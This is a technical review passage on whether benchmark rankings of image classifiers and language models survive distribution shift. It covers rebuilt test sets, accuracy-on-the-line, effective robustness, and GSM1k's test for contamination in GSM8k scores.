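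Every model did worse on the new images than on the original test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet. Chance can't explain drops of this size, since a score on 10,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of at most one point either way.

The models' ranking hardly changed on the new images. The leader on CIFAR-10 stayed first, scoring 98.4% on the old images and 95.5% on the new ones, and the oldest methods stayed near the bottom. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third place and the fourth-ranked model rose to first. These two models had scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones after rounding. Each new score was uncertain by about 0.9 points, so the change in their order may be due to chance. The old scores correctly identified the leading group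 but couldn't reliably identify the best model within it.

A straight line describes the relationship between the two scores well. In percentages, the fitted lines are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A CIFAR-10 model that scores 90% on the original test should get about 79% on the new pictures, and one that scores 95% should get about 88%. The better model's lead grows from 5 points to more than 8.

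Recht and colleagues regard these slopes as evidence against adaptive overfitting. The later, higher-scoring models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so their scores should have dropped the most if their gains were not real. The researchers concede that this comparison would not detect inflation that raised all the scores equally, but such inflation would not have affected the ranking.

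The researchers favor the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder. For each picture, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its class. The average share was 73% in the main new ImageNet set and 71% in the original. They then built a set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original. On a set of the most frequently selected pictures, it was 2.1 points above. All three new sets came from the same source and had correct labels, and in each one the models' scores plotted against their original scores lay close to a straight line. The way the researchers chose the pictures strongly affected the size of the drop but barely changed the models' ranking.

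### How a single skill would preserve the order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of these lines, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each picture has a difficulty t, and each classifier has a single number s for its skill. The classifier labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

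Φ((s − m) / √(σ² + 1)).

If σ is 1 on both the old and new tests and the mean difficulty m rises from 0 to 1, the accuracy of a classifier with skill s = 2 falls from 92% to 76%, and that of one with s = 1 falls from 76% to 50%. The weaker classifier loses more, as weaker classifiers did on the rebuilt test sets. No choice of m and σ can reverse the ranking of the two classifiers, because accuracy always rises with s.

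The classifiers' ranking stays the same under the model because of its assumptions that one number sums up each classifier and that the same pictures are hard for all of them. These assumptions can fail for language models. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 swapped ranks in the compass task, so no single scale of difficulty fits both.

The formula also gives a better way to plot the scores. If we undo Φ, each accuracy becomes (s − m)/√(σ² + 1), and the values on the new test set are a linear function of those on the old one. This is the probit scale, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations. On it, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3, so going from 97.7% to 99.9% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 84%. The scale keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, but it can raise or lower Pearson's r.

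### The accuracy line across 3,000 models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of the models and their intermediate versions. Some were modern neural networks, and others used much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the default data, tested them on both datasets and fitted a line to the results on the probit scale.

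| Default data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-drawn objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
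| Satellite pictures | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, and for a straight line it equals the square of Pearson's r. Values above 0.99 surprised researchers because earlier theory had only limited how far apart a model's two accuracies could be, and within that limit the models could have ranked in almost any order.

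On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Because of this variation, the collection contains some very weak models, including ones trained on 1% of the data, and such a wide range of accuracy raises the correlation. With an R² of 0.995, the scatter around the line is about 7% as large as the spread along it. Among models with a tenth of that spread and the same scatter, r would fall from above 0.99 to about 0.82. Part of the scatter is sampling error, so a larger test set would raise the 0.82 somewhat.

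The trend was weaker or absent in three settings, including a version of the wildlife photos that divided the default pictures differently between training and testing. Another was Camelyon17, in which models classify tissue images from breast cancer patients by whether they contain tumour. The default images come from some hospitals and the shifted ones from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% default accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the score for guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The default score was therefore almost useless for predicting a model's accuracy at the new hospital.

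The trend also weakened under some of the artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a collection of altered CIFAR-10 images. Fog barely weakened it, but adding random noise to the pixels reduced R² to 0.44. Miller and colleagues built a mathematical model to investigate why noise disturbs the ranking more than fog does.

### Which changes keep the line and which break it

Their model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A picture is a list x of d numbers. Pictures of class y are scattered around the point yμ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of the weighted sum θ·x. On the probit scale, its default accuracy is

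z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. This is the distance from a class's centre to the boundary between the two answers, measured in standard deviations.

The shift changes both the centres and the scatter. The new centre is αμ + βΔ, where α strengthens or weakens the original signal, Δ is a random direction and β is how far the centre moves that way. The new standard deviation is γσ. Putting these into the formula for z gives the shifted accuracy on the probit scale:

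z′ = (α/γ)z + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term multiplies every classifier's z by the same number, which gives a line with slope α/γ. The second term depends on how closely Δ lines up with a classifier's weights, so it differs between classifiers and could change their order. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so this term is usually tiny and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

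Miller and colleagues simulated the model with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, which gives the predicted line a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale. A classifier with 97.7% default accuracy, or 2 on that scale, should drop to 1.4, or 92%. One with 84% should drop to 76%. The simulated classifiers followed the predicted line, including the nonlinear ones, which the proof does not cover.

The argument requires Δ to be independent of the classifiers. An adversary who inspects the classifiers before choosing Δ can lower some of their scores far more than others. Pretraining (training a model on other data before the task itself) can also break the connection between default and shifted scores. If the other data contain information about Δ, a pretrained model can score above the line.

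Classifiers can also fall off the line if the shift changes the relative amounts of variation in different features. Suppose classifier A relies on a feature whose class centres are 1 unit from the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and classifier B relies on one whose centres are 3 units away, with a standard deviation of 2. On the original test data, A's centres are 2 standard deviations from the boundary and it gets 97.7% right, while B's are 1.5 away and it gets 93.3%. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features raises the standard deviation of A's feature from 0.5 to about 1.1, but that of B's only from 2 to about 2.2. A's accuracy therefore drops to 81%, below B's 91%. If the shift had instead doubled both standard deviations, A would have stayed ahead, with 84% to B's 77%.

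Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. They replaced the ordinary noise with noise that varied across pixels in the same pattern as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports their explanation for noise, but the theory is too simple to predict which real changes will preserve the linear relationship. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain why fog and noise give different results.

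### Effective robustness

The line also gives a fairer comparison of how models cope with a shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher after the shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Ranking models by shifted accuracy favours those that score higher on the original test, and comparing drops does not account for the fact that models with different original scores usually lose different amounts.

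They propose to measure effective robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that the trend predicts from its default score. On the ImageNet line above, a model with 80% default accuracy should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A model with 70% default accuracy should score 57.5%. If it scores 61%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points, which is higher, but it is still 10 points behind. (Taori and colleagues fit the trend on a stretched scale much like the probit scale, and the straight line here is a simplification.)

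A model falls behind a lower-ranked model on the shifted data only if the lower-ranked model's effective robustness is higher by more than the gap between their predicted scores. On the ImageNet line, a 1-point lead on the original test set becomes a predicted lead of 1.11 points, so a small advantage in effective robustness can reverse it. Reversing a 10-point lead would take an advantage of more than 11 points.

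Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that few beat the shifted-data accuracy predicted from their standard scores by even a modest margin. On tests with newly collected pictures, the main exceptions among accurate models had trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. One model trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, a gap called effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above theirs. Extra data didn't always help, since a model trained on 300 million pictures scored 0.23 points below its prediction. Standard scores therefore predicted shifted scores well, except when comparing models whose scores were close.

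A model with high effective robustness can also be a poor choice. Some of the models were trained to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on a test that used the worst result from a group of neighbouring video frames. But networks of one common type scored 8.5 points lower with this training than without it, because the training had reduced their default accuracy so much.

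The way testers select pictures can also make the relationship between standard and shifted accuracy nonlinear. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a particular ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network on the standard test scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, ImageNet-A accuracy rose steeply with standard accuracy. Standard scores were therefore useful for ranking the better models on this test, but not the weaker ones.

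### Datasets where higher default scores go with lower shifted scores

Miller and colleagues' plot for Camelyon17 shows no clear trend. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same dataset more closely and found negative correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They were replying in part to a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, who had found several patterns across many datasets but never a trade-off between the two.

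Teney and colleagues started with ten networks of the same type, which the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, to produce 1,000 ordinary models. For nearly all ten networks, default and shifted accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes varied. Default accuracy varied little, though, and the pattern is hard to see without enlarging the plots.

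To get models with a wider range of accuracies, the researchers used a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. This produced 24,000 more models. Among these, shifted accuracy first rose with default accuracy and then fell, so the models with the highest default accuracy were not the most accurate at the new hospital.

Earlier studies could have missed this trade-off because of the models they included. When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks in one plot and included only the ordinary models with ten passes, the negative trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal default scores and very different shifted scores, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Researchers who keep only the versions with the highest default accuracy will also miss any trade-off, since they discard models with lower default accuracy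 but higher accuracy on shifted data. Testing many types of network doesn't necessarily help, because different types often learn similar features.

Teney and colleagues also tested five datasets other than the cancer images, using standard networks and several common training methods, and found negative correlations of varying strength in four. In two of those four, the trade-off appeared both between training methods and between successive versions of the same model.

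A misleading feature is enough to cause the reversal. Suppose that a classifier can identify an object by its shape, which works for 85% of pictures, or by its background, which works for 95% of default pictures but only 5% of shifted ones, because the classes have swapped backgrounds. A classifier that uses the background for a randomly chosen fraction p of the pictures scores 85 + 10p on default pictures and 85 − 80p on shifted ones. It loses eight points on shifted pictures for each point it gains on default ones, so the correlation between the two scores is exactly −1 across classifiers that differ only in p. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple linear model, in which adding a misleading feature reduces the default error and increases the shifted error.

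How often this happens in practice is unknown, as they acknowledge. The evidence from Camelyon17 comes mostly from versions of the same network and from models trained to differ from one another, so it applies more clearly to a developer deciding when to stop training than to a buyer comparing finished products. But the buyer is affected too, because developers often choose which version to release by its default score. Every model on the leaderboard may therefore have been trained past the point where it would work best for some other use, and the leaderboard does not list the versions that would have done better.

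### Wrong labels combined with misleading features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately reversed the correlation between default and shifted accuracy. They labelled the handwritten digits in MNIST by whether each was below five, changed some of the labels at random, and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. Then they trained small networks until their outputs matched every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Default and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models with higher default accuracy had lower shifted accuracy.

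The researchers repeated this on satellite images, using a version of the data in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. They trained more than 400 models of five standard types, with different widths and training settings. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean. It became negative when the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the models fitted all of them. For models that had not fitted every wrong label, for example because training had stopped early or the network was smaller, the correlation was positive again but weaker than with clean labels.

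To explain this, Sanyal and colleagues separate the features that determine the correct label from "nuisance" features that don't. A model can't use the relevant features to memorise a wrong label, because they point to the right one. It has to use nuisance features, so its weights on them grow. These weights do little harm on default data, where the nuisance features tend to cancel out, but a shift can move many of them in a harmful direction at once.

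For linear classifiers, they prove that three conditions together are enough to make errors likely after a shift:

- The classifier gives at least a certain weight to each of the nuisance features it uses, and no weight is extremely large.
- On average, the shift moves these features against the classifier's weights.
- The pictures that the classifier gets right are close enough to the boundary for this movement to carry them across.

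Let k be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, w and W the smallest and largest sizes of its weights on them, and g the average movement against the weights. Let C be the greatest distance of a correctly classified picture from the boundary, measured by the classifier's output, and s the spread of the shift. The chance of an error is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(wg − C/k)² / (2s²W²).

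For example, if 30 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.1 and move one unit in the harmful direction on average, with s = 1, the total movement is 30 × 0.1 = 3. If no picture is more than 2 from the boundary, Γ is about 1.67 and at least 81% of pictures on that side of the boundary will change to the wrong label. With 10 such features, the total movement is only 1, and the third condition fails for the pictures furthest from the boundary.

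By the same reasoning, more data can make the problem worse. A larger training set with the same proportion of wrong labels contains more wrong labels in total, so the model needs more nuisance features to memorise them. In a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, adding data always raised default accuracy. Shifted accuracy also rose when the labels were clean, but it fell when some were wrong.

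Sanyal and colleagues found that the correlation on their two image datasets reversed only when the data had both wrong labels and misleading features. Their 50% label noise rate on the satellite images is extreme. Teney and colleagues found negative correlations without adding any wrong labels, so the combination is probably not the only way to get a reversal.

### Checking the trend without labels

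Default scores predict shifted scores well when the models lie on a line, but checking for a line seems to require correct labels for the new data. Anyone with enough of these labels could test the models on the new data directly instead of predicting their scores.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for labels by measuring how often two neural networks give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. For each pair of networks, they plotted agreement on shifted data against agreement on default data, again on the probit scale. Agreement followed a line in the same cases as accuracy, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

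| Shifted data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 test set | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Another new CIFAR-10 test set | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photos | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

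A tester can therefore check how closely a set of models agree on unlabelled new data before choosing one. If the agreement lies close to a line, choosing the model with the highest default accuracy is reasonable. For Camelyon17, the low R² would have been a reason not to rely on the default ranking.

The agreement line also gives an estimate of shifted accuracy. On the first new CIFAR-10 test set, it has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A default accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale, so the estimate is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.9%. On the other new CIFAR-10 set, where the slopes of the two lines differ significantly, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The method's average error was 1.2 percentage points on the first set, 3.9 on the second and 8.3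 on Camelyon17.

This method can't predict a change in ranking, because it applies the same rising line to every model and so always reproduces the default ranking. Baek and colleagues give a refined version that uses each model's agreement with the others, which could in principle place a lower-ranked model first. But its average error was 1.1 points on the first CIFAR-10 set and 2.1 on ImageNet, more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

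The link between agreement and accuracy has been observed but not proven, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that it always holds. The slopes for agreement and accuracy did not match for older kinds of classifier. Misleading features are a particular problem because two models that rely on the same background will agree with each other and both be wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that with such features, accuracy and agreement both follow moon-shaped curves, with the agreement curve above the accuracy curve. Estimates based on agreement would then tend to be too high, although the tester should be able to recognize the problem from the bend.

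### What carries over to language models

Language research has found both patterns. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work that rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and also found a linear trend. Teney and colleagues reviewed published results and found a negative relationship on three benchmarks of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The shifts in those benchmarks were severe, and they also found a positive relationship on question-answering tests with milder shifts. They cite research by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which versions that differed only in their random seed scored about the same on a standard inference benchmark but very differently on another, HANS.

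In most of the image studies, the models whose scores on the original and shifted tests fell along one line had all learned the task from the same training set. Miller and colleagues found that models trained differently could follow another line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on wildlife photos had a different trend from networks trained on the wildlife photos alone. ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 without any training on it also left the usual line, losing less accuracy on the rebuilt test set. If two models follow different lines, the one that scores higher on the original test can score lower on the shifted test, even when each lies exactly on its own line. Language models from different companies have trained on different text, so there is less reason to expect a single line for all of them.

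A model's result on one altered test may also be a poor guide to its result on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines this for language models trained further on natural language inference. Better models tend to do better on every test, which makes any two altered tests look related. The study therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes what the default score already predicts. If two altered tests have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other, and of r₁ and r₂ with the default score, the partial correlation is

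(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose that scores on two altered tests each have a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the standard test and 0.9 with each other. The partial correlation between the altered tests, controlling for the standard score, is then about −0.03. A model that beats the score predicted from its standard result on one altered test is therefore no more likely to do so on the other.

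## New maths problems matched to an old benchmark

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By April 2024 the best language models scored over 95% on the set, but its test questions had been online for years, so a high score might come from memory.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this by commissioning GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to resemble GSM8k as closely as possible. The team worked at Scale AI, a company that hires people to write and label data for AI developers. They borrowed the design from Recht and colleagues' rebuilt image test sets, but contamination is a more direct threat here because a language model may have trained on both the test questions and the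 answers, whereas the image classifiers had not trained on their test pictures.

### How people wrote and matched the problems

Scale AI's annotators each saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem that took that many steps. They were not allowed to use chatbots. The researchers asked for the same mix of step counts as in GSM8k. They estimated those counts from the calculations marked in GSM8k's written solutions, and concede that this is only a rough guide to difficulty.

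A separate group then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8k's, and language models do worse with large numbers, so the researchers dropped more problems until the answer sizes matched. This left 1,250 problems in the first version of the study and 1,205 in the revised one.

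They also checked the match in three ways. In the first check, 19 people saw sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% expected by chance. Guessing alone would give a result at least that far from 20% about one time in nine, so this is not clear evidence that people could tell the two benchmarks apart.

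In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems are no harder and perhaps slightly easier. But 14 people are too few to be sure, given standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the data are compatible with people solving, on average, anything from half a problem fewer to one problem more on GSM1k.

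The third check used two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, that could not have trained on GSM8k. Both did about equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k, but this is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, because the models solved very few problems in either. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 5.9% on GSM8k and 5.6% on GSM1k.

### Which models lost points

In the revised study, scores on the new problems were up to 8 percentage points lower, compared with up to 13 in the first version. Nearly all versions and sizes of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, lost little or nothing. Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model tested, scored 85.3% on both the old and new problems.

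Zhang and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k. They regard this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The researchers' selection method probably contributed too, because choosing models for their high scores will include some whose scores are inflated.

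In the first version's results, every model that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8k did worse on GSM1k. A slightly harder GSM1k could cause this, because a small increase in difficulty lowers middling scores the most. On the probit scale from the image studies, a drop of 0.1 lowers a score of 50% by about 4 points and a score of 90% by about 2. But a general increase in difficulty can't explain why models with similar GSM8k scores fell by very different amounts. Xwin-Math-7B fell from 52.9% to 42.8%, while Llama 2 70B fell only from 53.7% to 51.6%.

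### The order of the models

The study reports each model's drop in score but does not report a correlation between the two rankings. The values below were calculated for this comparison from the study's results tables.

| Version and models | Number of models | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, all | 65 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| First version, above 70% on GSM8k | 23 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
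| Revised version, all | 63 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Revised version, above 70% on GSM8k | 28 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Across all models, GSM8k scores predict the GSM1k ranking almost perfectly, partly because the scores range so widely, from about 2% to over 90%. Among models scoring above 70%, about one pair in twelve changes order between the two benchmarks in the revised version, and about one in six in the first version.

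Some of the disagreement in the first version may come from the test. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 87.6% on the new problems in the first version and 89.5% in a later appendix, while GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large scored the same in both. A revision that raises only some models' scores can change the ranking even though the models did not change.

The first version also tested each model with two prompts. The standard prompt contains five worked examples from GSM8k's training set. The alternative contains eight examples from elsewhere and uses a different answer format. These three pairs change order with the standard prompt (scores in per cent, with the model that leads on GSM8k first):

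| Pair | GSM8k, standard | GSM1k, standard | GSM8k, alternative | GSM1k, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct / Mistral Large | 85.9 / 85.3 | 76.0 / 85.3 | 88.5 / 85.4 | 84.3 / 85.7 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k / GPT-3.5 | 78.2 / 76.0 | 68.4 / 75.3 | 80.1 / 74.2 | 76.3 / 75.9 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B / DBRX base | 74.5 / 72.7 | 61.1 / 71.5 | 78.2 / 71.8 | 64.5 / 68.5 |

With the standard prompt, the two models in each pair were close on GSM8k and far apart on GSM1k. A buyer who treated those GSM8k scores as a tie would have been misled more by their closeness than by their order. With the alternative prompt, Phi-3-mini kept a tiny lead over GPT-3.5, and Mixtral trailed Mistral Large by only 1.4 points. Math-Shepherd's reversal is the most convincing of the three because it led by 6.4 points on GSM8k and trailed by 4.0 on GSM1k.

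On average, the alternative prompt reduced the drop by about one point. The effect was much larger for the base version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose drop shrank from 9.2 points to 1.9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that worked examples from GSM8k may trigger a model's memory of the benchmark. When they later tried GSM8k examples in the alternative format, results varied considerably with the examples chosen. The broad pattern held, but the exact order of the models depended heavily on the prompt.

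### How marking changed the ranking

The marking program takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it marks a response wrong if the model mentions another number after the right answer. It also sometimes rejects "24.0" when the answer is "24". The researchers had people read the responses of 11 models and pick out the intended answers. This raised Claude 3 Opus's GSM1k score from 82.5% to 95.2% and moved it from eighth place to first. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from tenth to fourth.

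Changing the marking method altered the ranking of these 11 models more than changing the problems did. When people extracted the answers, the GSM8k and GSM1k rankings had a tau of 0.84 (again calculated from the published scores). On GSM1k, the rankings based on answers extracted by a program and by people had a tau of only 0.39.

The drops themselves changed little, because models lose points for bad formatting on both sets. But human marking removed most of the Claude models' apparent gains on the new problems. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 2.5 points with automatic marking and 0.7 with human marking, and Claude 3 Opus went from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 0.3. Automatic marking can also hide a drop. DeepSeek-Math 7B RL scored 18.5% on GSM8k and 20.7% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, but 75.4% and 64.6% with the alternative. Formatting probably caused the low scores with the standard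 prompt, which made a drop of 10.8 points look like a gain of 2.2.

### When contamination reverses a ranking

A simple model shows how memorised answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a model can solve a share s of new problems, and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share m of the public test. It gets a public problem right if it has memorised the answer or can solve the problem anyway. Its two scores are

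public score = s + m(1 − s)

new score = s,

so its drop is m(1 − s).

If all models have memorised the same share of the public test, stronger models still score higher on it, so the ranking stays the same on new problems. The ranking can change if some models have memorised more than others. For example, a model that solves 50% of new problems and has memorised 30% of the public test scores 65% on it (the memorised 30% plus half of the remaining 70%). That puts it 5 points ahead of a model that has memorised none of the test and solves 60% of problems, but it trails that model by 10 points on new problems.

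*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that were deliberately overfitted to public test sets. On GSM8k, four of these versions scored between 98.2% and 99.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the public HELM leaderboard, scored 95.6%. A fifth scored 0.3%, probably because its training had left GSM8k out. The inflation is obvious in this extreme case because GPT-2 is known to be weak at maths, but smaller inflation would be hard to notice when comparing two similar models.

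The formula also explains why a strong model can be contaminated but show only a small drop. If a model has memorised 12% of the old test, its score falls by 6 points on new problems if it solves half of them, but by only 1.2 points if it solves 90%. A 1.2-point drop is about as large as the random error in comparing scores on two tests of roughly 1,200 problems each.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the scores of leading models dropped only slightly. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8k, or their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large showed no drop and it seems unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination.

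Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, lost 6 points in the revised study but still solved over half of the new problems. By the formula, memorising only about 12% of the test would account for the whole drop. A model can therefore have real skill even if its score is inflated. In the study's first version, Phi-2 led Llama 2 70B by 3.2 points on GSM8k and trailed it by 2.1 on GSM1k. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, so Phi-2 appears to have performed about as well as a model 26 times its size.

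### The link between likelihood and drop

The researchers looked for more direct evidence of memorisation. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and it usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on. For each GSM8k test example, the researchers added up the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the example's text. They divided the total by the number of characters so that they could compare models that split text differently. A higher average over the test set is a sign that the model may have seen the test set in training.

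Models with higher likelihoods tended to have larger drops. The revised study's abstract gives a Spearman's r² of 0.36 for this relationship, but its main text gives 0.36 as the rank correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03. The abstract's figure implies a correlation of 0.6, with likelihood accounting for 36% of the variation in the ranking of drops, while the main text's figure implies that it accounts for only 13%. The p-value fits the weaker correlation better. A correlation of 0.36 would have that p-value with about 36 models, which is plausible for this study, while a correlation of 0.6 would have it with only about 13.

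Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest likelihood and its Instruct version the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 9.2 and 9.9 points. Math-Shepherd had the largest drop in the first version but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on the correct chains of reasoning for GSM8k without the questions. The Llemma models hardly dropped, although they had high likelihoods and their published training data contain several GSM8k problems.

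Contamination is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Developers might also collect training problems similar to GSM8k's, or release the version of a model that scores best on it. Either could inflate the model's GSM8k score even if it has never seen a test question. The cause of the inflation makes no difference to the ranking, but it matters to a developer who wants to prevent it, because deleting test questions from the training data would only address contamination.

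The evidence that memorisation causes the drops also depends on the match between the two sets. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that a drop on GSM1k could equally come from an imperfect match, or from a kind of difficulty the researchers didn't measure. It proposes testing whether superficial features alone can distinguish the two sets. If they do no better than chance, the matching worked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly treats the likelihood result as evidence of exposure that doesn't rule out other causes.

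### The release of GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private to prevent contamination. They promised to publish it when three open models with different origins had reached 95%, or at the end of 2025, whichever came first. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard ranked 16 models on GSM1k with human marking. When the company retired it in January 2025, Llama 3.1 405B, with 95.6%, was the only open-weight model on it above 95%. By then, the new problems were too easy to separate the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 96.6%, and the top seven were within 2 points of each other, with margins of error of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

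The dataset is now on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. The files seem to date from about March 2025, but they may have become public later, since the listing gives no publication date and Hugging Face lets companies upload datasets privately first. Researchers outside Scale AI had used the problems by January 2026, so the company seems to have released them roughly when it promised. Models trained since the release may have seen GSM1k too, so a small drop from GSM8k is weaker evidence that their GSM8k scores are free of contamination.

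*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used GSM1k to investigate a suspicious ranking on GSM8k, where general-purpose models called SDAR-Chat sometimes beat models trained specially for reasoning. The researchers suspected contamination and tested the SDAR-Chat models on GSM1k, where scores were 2% to 7% lower. SDAR-4B-Chat, for example, scored 86.1% on GSM8k and 82.6% on GSM1k. The result fits their suspicion, but they compared only the SDAR-Chat models' scores on the two benchmarks. To show that contamination had reversed the ranking, they would also need the reasoning models' scores on GSM1k.

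### New and obscure contest problems

School arithmetic no longer separates the best models, so researchers have turned to harder contest problems. New contest problems are more difficult to match to old ones. GSM1k's annotators could write hundreds of problems with a given number of steps, but few people can write an olympiad problem exactly as hard as an existing one.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a collection of mathematical proofs written by language models. To check for contamination, its creators compared the models' accuracy on famous contests, such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad, with their accuracy on lesser-known ones, many of which the creators had to translate into English. The models were more likely to have seen the famous problems in training, yet they did notably worse on them. The creators conclude that difficulty affected the scores far more than contamination did.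 This doesn't rule out contamination, because the scores on the famous problems might have been even lower without it.

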